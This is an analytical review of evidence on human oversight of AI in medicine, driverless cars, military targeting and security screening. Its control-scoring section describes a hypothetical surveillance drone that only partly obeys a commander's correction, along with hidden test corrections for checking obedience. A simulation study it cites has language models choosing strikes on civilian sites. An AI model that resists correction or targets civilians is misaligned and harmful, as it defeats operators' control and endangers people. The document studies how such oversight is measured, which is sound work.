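Software companies have plenty of logs, but they rarely assign oversight arrangements at random and track the resulting harm. Medical researchers sometimes do, although most evaluations of AI agents are much narrower. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 83% of evaluations covered technical correctness and only 5% followed a system's behaviour over time. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in Sweden, is a rare case in which researchers measured safety, useful completion and review burden in the same patients.

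### One reader or two

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. This small gain requires twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

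Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists first looked at the images without the program's marks on suspicious areas, then with them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

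| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

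*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and 44.2% fewer readings by radiologists, with almost the same number of false positives.

The saving in radiologists' time may differ from 44%, because the trial counted readings but did not time them. A radiologist who reads alone may take longer, and the two-step reading of higher-risk images could also add time. The trial also can't separate the effects of the risk score, the marks and the choice of one reader or two, so a hospital that copied only the cut in second readings would have no good reason to expect to find more cancers.

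### The safety test that took years

When radiologists find no cancer on a woman's mammogram, she doesn't get a biopsy to confirm the result. Doctors discover a missed cancer only when it causes symptoms or a later examination finds it. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

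The number of cancers found at screening is a poor substitute for this count, because screening can pick up more slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone while still missing dangerous ones. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (not spread into surrounding tissue). Some of the 76 may be overdiagnosis, though most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, as expected with early detection.

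In 2023 Lång and colleagues reported a first safety check on about 80,000 women and concluded that the method was safe. To pass, the AI group needed more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. It had 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group. The result was reassuring, but the requirement was lenient, because the AI group could have passed with about 40% fewer detected cancers than the control group.

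To pass the stricter main test, the AI-supported method could lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. Because fewer than 2 women in 1,000 develop one, the researchers needed about 100,000 participants and had to follow them for two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined the trial.

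There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed the trial's main test because the upper limit was below 1.20. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the limit above 1.20, and the trial would have failed. The best estimate is still favourable, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is stronger than the data allow, because the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance.

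The trial doesn't show whether the method saves lives. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. All the reading took place at one centre, where only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so a less experienced team might do worse. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies, rather than the program's developer, funded the trial, which makes its results more credible than most in this field.

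Software can also change faster than a trial can finish. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* later compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45%. The update therefore helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding, and a hospital that judged it only on those cancers would overestimate its benefit.

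### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work, whereas the AI in MASAI decided how much human checking each case got. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As the officers fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult reviews each part of the visit for errors. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

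*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI tool. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

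Penda worked hard to limit interruptions. A green tick means that the tool found no problems, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may ignore, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge. In testing, the tool gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red for problems such as missing vital signs. Acknowledging a red alert could also trigger another check of unfinished notes, and then another alert, so engineers changed what starts a check. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

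Fewer alerts did not ensure that clinicians acted on them. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35–40%, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then fixed delays in the software, appointed experienced users to coach colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Before these changes, clinicians with the tool had made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance.

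The colours are a rough guide to quality. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. A clinician who took green as an all-clear would therefore miss many of the errors the raters found. The ratings themselves were uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

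The median visit also lasted longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the extra 3.4 minutes are typical, clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although the same minutes also helped them avoid other kinds of error. That may be worthwhile, but a busy clinic would see fewer patients unless it hired more staff.

OpenAI, the developer, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's role could distort the comparison. A harder problem is that the physicians rated written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

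### Whether Kenyan patients did better

A second study reviewed an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of those the advice reached the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final notes. The tool may still have done more good than harm, but these counts do not show how serious each case was.

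Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from the same version had found no unsafe ones. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or seen quite different cases. An organisation's finding of "no unsafe outputs" is therefore weak evidence of safety until outsiders have checked some of the same cases.

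Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a 2025 randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the newer tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

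After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference, which is plausible because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. The trial appears to rule out a large harm or benefit in treatment failure, but a modest benefit remains possible.

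This is consistent with the earlier fall in errors. Physicians had found a treatment error in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors evidently had no consequence detectable within two weeks, so even a real reduction in them might prevent few failures. Clinicians in the trial who had the tool also recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans in their notes.

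Two weeks of follow-up is too short to capture some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Sending that child home undiagnosed might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. Rare harms are also hard to measure. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, and detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

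The tool's benefit may be getting lost because clinicians often don't fully follow its advice. Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinicians' decision was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike in the earlier study, Penda added no incentives to use the tool. Visits took about 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians may have spent less time on the alerts.

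According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation funded this trial. Several of its authors work for Penda, but it is more independent than the OpenAI study, so its less impressive result deserves more weight in judging whether patients benefit.

### Letting AI act on some cases alone

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, described at the start, goes further than MASAI or Penda because the AI can eventually renew a prescription before any clinician sees it. The only results so far cover its first five months, when the company's physicians disputed 9% of the renewals the AI recommended.

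The 250 renewals that physicians check beforehand and the 1,000 they check afterwards are too few to rule out uncommon harms. If none of the first 250 was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 was dangerous, the rate could still be as high as about 0.24%, or roughly 1 in 400. Applying the first threshold to each category of medication, as Fortune described, would provide more data overall but no more about any one category. The state should therefore make wider autonomy depend on the errors found as well as the number of renewals reviewed.

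Agreement between a physician and the AI is also very different from the kind of outcome that MASAI measured. The closest equivalent to an interval cancer would be a hospital visit caused by a drug that the AI renewed and nobody questioned. To find such cases, the state would have to follow patients for months and compare them with similar patients who renewed through an ordinary clinic. It should also follow the patients whom the AI sent to a doctor, in case some ran out of medicine while waiting.

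Utah widens autonomy in steps. Another option is to decide case by case, as in READY's audits of hospital records. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested a version of this on a small AI model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then reviews the evidence without seeing its diagnosis or reasoning, and rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is enough to support a diagnosis. Hiding the reasoning prevents a persuasive but wrong explanation from raising the score.

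The hospital accepts the model's diagnoses for the half of cases with the highest scores and sends the rest to clinicians. It must first test this arrangement on its own past cases. If the lower confidence bound on accuracy among accepted cases is below 95%, the model works through each case five times, and the hospital accepts only diagnoses on which the runs agree closely. If that also falls short, clinicians review every case.

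| Test cases | Right overall | Right in the accepted half | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% | Accept half after one run |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% | Five runs needed |
| Nine specialties (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% | Clinicians review everything |
| Liver cancer, full records (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% | Clinicians review everything |

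On the seven acute conditions, the accepted half contained 3 of the model's 88 wrong diagnoses. The other 85 were among the 276 cases sent to clinicians, so a reviewer would find an error in almost a third of those cases. If clinicians got 90% of them right, overall accuracy would be about 94%. Most of the remaining errors would come from the clinicians' half, and improving the AI's score would do little to reduce them.

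The liver-cancer system could still fail a test with 98.9% accuracy, well above the target, because each test used only about 60 accepted cases. With so few, one wrong diagnosis is enough to fail. This strictness is sensible because a more lenient test might have let some unsafe arrangements through. When Qiu and colleagues removed the scans from the records, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 84.6%.

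The score is designed to measure whether there is enough information, not whether the model interprets it correctly, so a wrong diagnosis can still score highly. In one case, the model had ample evidence of an inflamed gallbladder but diagnosed a less serious problem, and the case scored highly enough to enter the accepted half.

Qiu and colleagues used past records and, in three of the four sets, simulated patients. They did not measure how long clinicians would take or how many errors the clinicians would correct. One of the two lead authors works for Mindray, a medical equipment company. The study supports trying the method in a hospital while clinicians still review every case, but it doesn't yet support accepting half the diagnoses without review.

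### A good average and a closed freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has far more field data than any of these medical projects. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, and it depends on the choice of comparable drivers and on how many minor human crashes go unreported. An error in that baseline could change the figure, but only a very large error would eliminate the advantage.

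In ambiguous situations, such as when the road is obstructed, a Waymo car can request help from a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 assistants were on duty for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio suggests a low review burden, but it doesn't show how often cars request help, how long responses take or how often they are correct.

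Requests can also arrive all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo said the backlog delayed replies and contributed to congestion. Staffing that is enough for an average day can therefore fall short in an emergency, as the queueing models predict.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A remote assistant can help in such a situation only if the car detects that it needs help, and a car that wrongly classifies a closed lane as open may not request it.

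The 82% reduction in injury crashes is compatible with the suspension. Because nobody was hurt, the closures added nothing to the count of injury crashes. Even a crash with several deaths would barely have changed the figure. If human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 18, one more Waymo crash that killed several people in a road crew would have changed the reduction from 82% to 81%.

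An average over all roads can also hide a weakness on one kind of road, especially if the cars drive most of their miles elsewhere. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one makes a mistake at a road closure, others are likely to repeat it. Several driverless cars entering the same closure suggest a fault in the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who ignores a police roadblock can be dealt with through that driver's licence.

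One reasonable argument against the ban is that injuries could rise if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, because some passengers will now travel with more dangerous drivers. But a safety figure for all roads doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer on freeways, and road crews rely on every vehicle obeying a closure. The state's ban was also fairly narrow. As of 18 November, Waymo was still operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. However, Waymo also had problems off the freeways. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

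Road closures are rare, so more miles of ordinary driving would do little to answer the regulator's concern. Waymo could instead test its cars on closures on a track and in simulation, varying the signs, barriers and police instructions. It would need about 3,000 varied closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000. The regulator would also need to choose the test cases, or at least see them, so that the result did not rest on Waymo's analysis alone.

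## Military, policing and other security uses

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US officials treat "appropriate" as flexible because the right level of judgment varies between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon.

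The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can decide where, when and why to use a weapon, then release it to find and attack targets on its own. The Congressional Research Service (2026) warns that requiring human judgment over the use of force does not mean requiring a human in the loop. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true only if being "in the loop" includes deciding to deploy the weapon. An article in War on the Rocks recommends dropping the phrase because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack.

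Other parts of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request more input. The operator's screen must show the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The original 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an "unintended engagement" as force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to target, including excessive collateral damage. Investigators could count these engagements as realised violations, at least when they learn of them.

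If a weapon needs this extra review, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets may therefore fall outside it, even if commanders nearly always follow the recommendations.

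These requirements come from the January 2023 version. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, and NOTUS reports an early September deadline. Meanwhile, the department is expanding its use of such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a December memo about a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

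Congress may write more detail into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the bill mostly requires that operators be able to oversee systems, not that they catch a set share of errors, though the records would let someone investigate. The bill's path through Congress was uncertain, and the office that would check the systems faced a proposed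 budget cut of two-thirds.

### What an exercise could measure

The UK opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* quotes this policy and describes NATO research that divides human control into six aspects, each a matter of degree. The right-hand column below suggests how an exercise might measure each aspect, and is not part of the NATO work.

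| Aspect of human control | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | How often operators pick an option the system did not recommend |
| Ability to change what the system does | Share of orders to stop or change course that take effect |
| Time to decide | Seconds between a warning and the last moment to intervene |
| Understanding of the situation | Share of planted errors about a target that operators notice |
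| Understanding of the system | Share of faulty or outdated data feeds that operators notice |
| Ability to predict behaviour | How often operators correctly predict the system's next action |

An exercise would also need to count wrongful engagements and missed threats together, because an air-defence crew that never fires would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft but let every missile through.

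Time may be the hardest of the six to provide. An Australian Army article in The Cove describes a coalition operation in which people have only seconds to authorise an attack. Boardman and McNeish point out that an enemy may also cut communications, or that there may be more systems than people can supervise. In those conditions people have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and against what a system may act. The relevant measure is then how often the system stays within those limits, because an operator's reaction time hardly matters when the operator can't reach the system.

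More human intervention isn't always better. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft, but a navy that judged their oversight by the number of corrections would encourage them to make dangerous ones.

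### A single score for control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring human control over military AI agents continuously during a mission. The framework tracks six things:

- whether agents interpret orders as intended
- how much corrections change their behaviour
- how closely their beliefs match the operator's
- how much of a budget for irreversible actions remains
- how recently the agents and operator exchanged updates
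- what share of the group is responding and behaving consistently

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the Control Quality Score is the lowest of them. As the score falls, software outside the agents restricts what they can do. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe behaviour.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing.

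| Minute | Event | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Normal operation |
| 23 | False sensor data convinces three drones that a valuable target is present | 0.64 | More frequent checks |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore it, and one only partly obeys | 0.58 | Reversible actions only |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.71 | More frequent checks |
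| 45 | A scheduled check succeeds | 0.86 | Normal operation |

Taking the lowest value is a sensible precaution, because the six measures average 0.78 at minute 28, and a score that high would have let the drones take irreversible actions. But the scores depend heavily on how Sahoo scales them. The noncompliant drone moved only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target, yet its response to correction scored 0.67 because Sahoo divided 0.4 by a target of 0.6. Without that division, the overall score would have dropped to 0.40, the edge of the range in which the drones need permission for every action.

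The recovery also conflicts with Sahoo's definitions. The budget for irreversible actions is a running total, so the remaining share can only fall during a mission. That share was 0.71 at minute 33, so the score could not have reached 0.86 at minute 45 unless somebody enlarged the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention.

A bigger limitation is that the score measures obedience and agreement, not whether the beliefs are correct. If the commander had also believed the false data, the drones' beliefs would have matched the commander's and the score would have stayed high. The score also leaves out the mission's outcome and the time the commander spent on extra checks. Sahoo has not tested the framework on real or simulated agents, so there is no evidence yet that a low score predicts harm.

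One of its components is still worth trying. The system would occasionally send the agents small, harmless corrections that they could not distinguish from routine orders, to test whether they obeyed. A military could run these tests in training long before it trusted a combined score.

### Buying software without an oversight check

A military has the best opportunity to demand such features before it buys a system. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Lugo and Davis examined how the US Department of Defense acquires software. They invented a program that combines sensor data and recommends targets to a human operator, then traced it through the documents its managers would have to produce during planning. They did the same for ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

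They rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting program, the guidance was explicit only on testing and evaluation, and partial on the other four subjects, including human oversight. The department has many principles on responsible AI, but its software process requires no document devoted to human oversight and has no review at which a program must show that operators can supervise or override the system. The program manager could therefore start development without having settled whether operators can do either. The flight planner needed such a check less, because a person can verify a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

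One analyst did all the rating, and the study covers planning on paper, so it doesn't show how often real programs neglect oversight. The main documents it lists also don't include Directive 3000.09, which provides a check through senior review of the weapons it covers. The gap is therefore probably most serious for targeting software that doesn't count as a weapon. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate route for AI within the software process, with required content on oversight. That content would be much more useful if it included the results of a test with operators, since they may not have time to provide the supervision described in a written plan.

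### Language models that choose targets

Militaries are also considering language models for planning operations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three models choose targets in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries and chose three actions per turn for each country over 14 turns. The 30 available actions included diplomacy, military strikes, strikes on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and strikes on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

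| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A deliberate strike on a purely civilian site breaches the principle of distinction, the law-of-war rule that attackers must tell civilian targets from military ones. Dual-use strikes may be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have made the models look more restrained than they were over the whole conflict.

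The denominator matters here too. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of its actions, yet most simulations contained at least one such strike.

All three models are old as of late 2026, so the figures don't show how current models would behave. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than the other two to strike a civilian site at least once in a simulation, but its number of civilian strikes differed with statistical clarity only from Gemini-2.5's. The casualty values are rough, and strikes on military targets have none, although they can also kill civilians. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and says it doesn't predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

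In a real headquarters, these choices would be violation attempts, because an officer could still reject them. The benchmark has no human reviewer and no human players for comparison. A military could fill both gaps by giving officers the models' proposals during an exercise, mixed with lawful ones, and recording which proposals they approve and how long they take to decide.

### Planted threats in airport X-rays

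Airport screening has the best-developed version of such a test. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The software then displays a message revealing the false threat, whether the screener flagged it or missed it. If the screener flagged it, they check the bag again without the inserted image. The software records the result, so managers can estimate how often screeners catch threats without putting real weapons in the queue.

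The tests may also improve the performance they measure. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting threats makes them less rare, which should help keep screeners alert. If an airport measured a good catch rate and then stopped the tests to save time, its screeners might therefore miss more threats than that rate suggested.

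Even a mature testing programme needs someone to check that every site reports its results. The US Government Accountability Office (2016), in *Aviation Security*, found that the Transportation Security Administration did not have complete threat-image results from airports, and recommended that it collect them and look for national trends. If the missing airports perform worse than the others, an average that leaves them out will be too high.

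Threat images also test only one part of the checkpoint. They don't test whether a screener would find a weapon hidden under a passenger's clothes, or find the right item when searching a flagged bag. The image library contains only threats that someone thought to include, and screeners may learn to recognise the inserted pictures. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole process and used people who were trying to avoid detection, so their results can't be compared with threat-image results. The leaked figure didn't include enough detail to tell which part of the process had failed.

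An organisation that oversees AI agents could copy the combination. It could plant errors frequently to track reviewers' attention cheaply, and occasionally have an outside team stage attacks to test whether the whole arrangement works.

### Sorting security alerts

Cyber defence analysts also search for rare threats, and controlled studies suggest that AI helps them work faster. Microsoft reported in 2024 that experienced analysts who used its Copilot for Security in a randomised trial were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 analysts investigated two simulated alerts, and those using Dropzone AI's tool were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. Microsoft sells Copilot for Security, and Dropzone AI commissioned the second study.

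Neither accuracy figure measures how many attacks were missed. The participants also had only a few prepared cases to investigate, whereas analysts at work must first find the few alerts worth investigating. At the large site mentioned earlier, only about 1 alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack, so a program that dismissed every alert there would be about 99.99% accurate while missing every attack.

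Suppose such a site gets 10,000 alerts a day, including one attack, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking all of them would take 500 hours a day. If AI dismisses 95% of the alerts, the review burden falls to 25 hours. But if it also dismisses 5% of the attacks, one gets through about every 20 days. If analysts spent another 25 hours a day rechecking a random 500 of the dismissed alerts, they would find a missed attack only about once a year. Staging known attacks would measure the missed-danger rate much faster, provided that the staged attacks resemble real ones.

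### Can human judgment be the main safeguard?

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some AI agents make human judgment ineffective even when a person formally decides. These agents are built on language models and combine battlefield data from many sources. Suppose a drone video shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message implies a different number of trucks. An older system would combine these reports by fixed rules. An agent could decide which source to trust, send another drone to look, and judge when it has enough evidence to recommend a target.

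The commander then sees a picture already shaped by the agent's decisions about what to look for and what to believe. International proposals on autonomous weapons rely on a person's judgment before a weapon is used. Davidovic argues that this safeguard fails if the agent has already settled the questions the person was supposed to judge. Militaries value the agents for the same initiative and interpretation, so removing those abilities would remove much of the benefit. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use this kind of agent for lethal decisions under current or foreseeable conditions, but regards a ban as unrealistic.

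Commanders have always relied on other people to assemble their picture of a situation, so dependence alone doesn't make their judgment worthless. A commander can question an analyst and learn over time whose reports to trust. Experiments could partly answer whether the same is possible with an AI agent. Researchers could plant errors in the combined picture and compare how many commanders notice them when an agent prepared it and when human staff did. Davidovic offers no such test and acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have gone in using agents to assemble these pictures.

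Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that police officers can check a narrow tool's output more easily than a general-purpose model's. An officer can weigh a match score for two faces against other information. But a model that summarises a case file does analysis the officer would otherwise do. To find an error, the officer must already know the right answer or work it out, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save. They conclude that police can get the promised savings only by relaxing oversight.

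The conclusion is strongest for omissions. Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to read a file and 20 to write a summary. With an AI draft, an officer who still reads the whole file saves at most 20 minutes. One who reads only the draft saves nearly an hour, mostly by not reading the file, but cannot notice if the draft omits a threat against a witness. The argument is weaker for tasks where checking is much easier than doing, such as confirming that a quoted statement appears in the file. Relins and Birks reason from the nature of the technology and did not time any officers.

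They also doubt that police can solve the problem by checking only high-stakes uses. An incident summary may seem routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. They want police to prefer narrow tools where these would work, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence on specific policing tasks. Forces could collect some of that evidence during a pause by running the models on closed cases, where mistakes would not affect a live investigation.

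Defenders of human control reply that someone must answer for the use of force. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment from experience in a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, though, as the title indicates, soldiers also make terrible mistakes. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, propose protecting ethical judgment and legal accountability through human control, limits built into the design and oversight throughout a system's life. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

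Kahn accepts that humans should be responsible for autonomous systems but argues that keeping a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because people rely too much on machines. On this view, militaries can hold commanders responsible for these systems, as they do when ships run aground, and should focus on testing, training and doctrine.

Much of this disagreement comes from using human judgment for two purposes, assigning responsibility and catching mistakes. A law can make a commander answerable for a strike even if the commander could not have recognised a mistake in it. Boardman and McNeish describe the danger of "nominal" control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. Responsibility is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but also to measure whether that person has the time and information to refuse, since punishing someone who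 had no real choice does not protect civilians. Where tests show that people miss most errors, safety should depend more on fixed limits on targets, areas and times, with a named commander answerable for setting them.

### Why the evidence stays thin

Militaries and police keep much of the data needed to measure outcomes secret, often for good reason. If an army published which decoys fooled its system, its enemies would use them. Outsiders therefore see official assurances and occasional leaks, neither of which reliably shows how many times a system was used. Independent evaluators with security clearance could examine the full records and publish a few totals, such as the number of uses and the number of unintended engagements.

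Adversaries also make test statistics less reliable. A system that passes thousands of random tests can still fail often in combat, because an enemy who finds one weakness will exploit it repeatedly. The directive addresses this by requiring testing against adaptive adversaries. These tests need to be repeated as the enemy's methods change.

Evaluators often cannot learn afterwards whether a decision was correct. Investigators may not be able to reach the site of a strike or establish who was killed. When an operator refuses to attack, nobody may ever learn whether the target was genuine. Similarly, if software gives a report low priority and no officer investigates it, police cannot find out whether it was serious.

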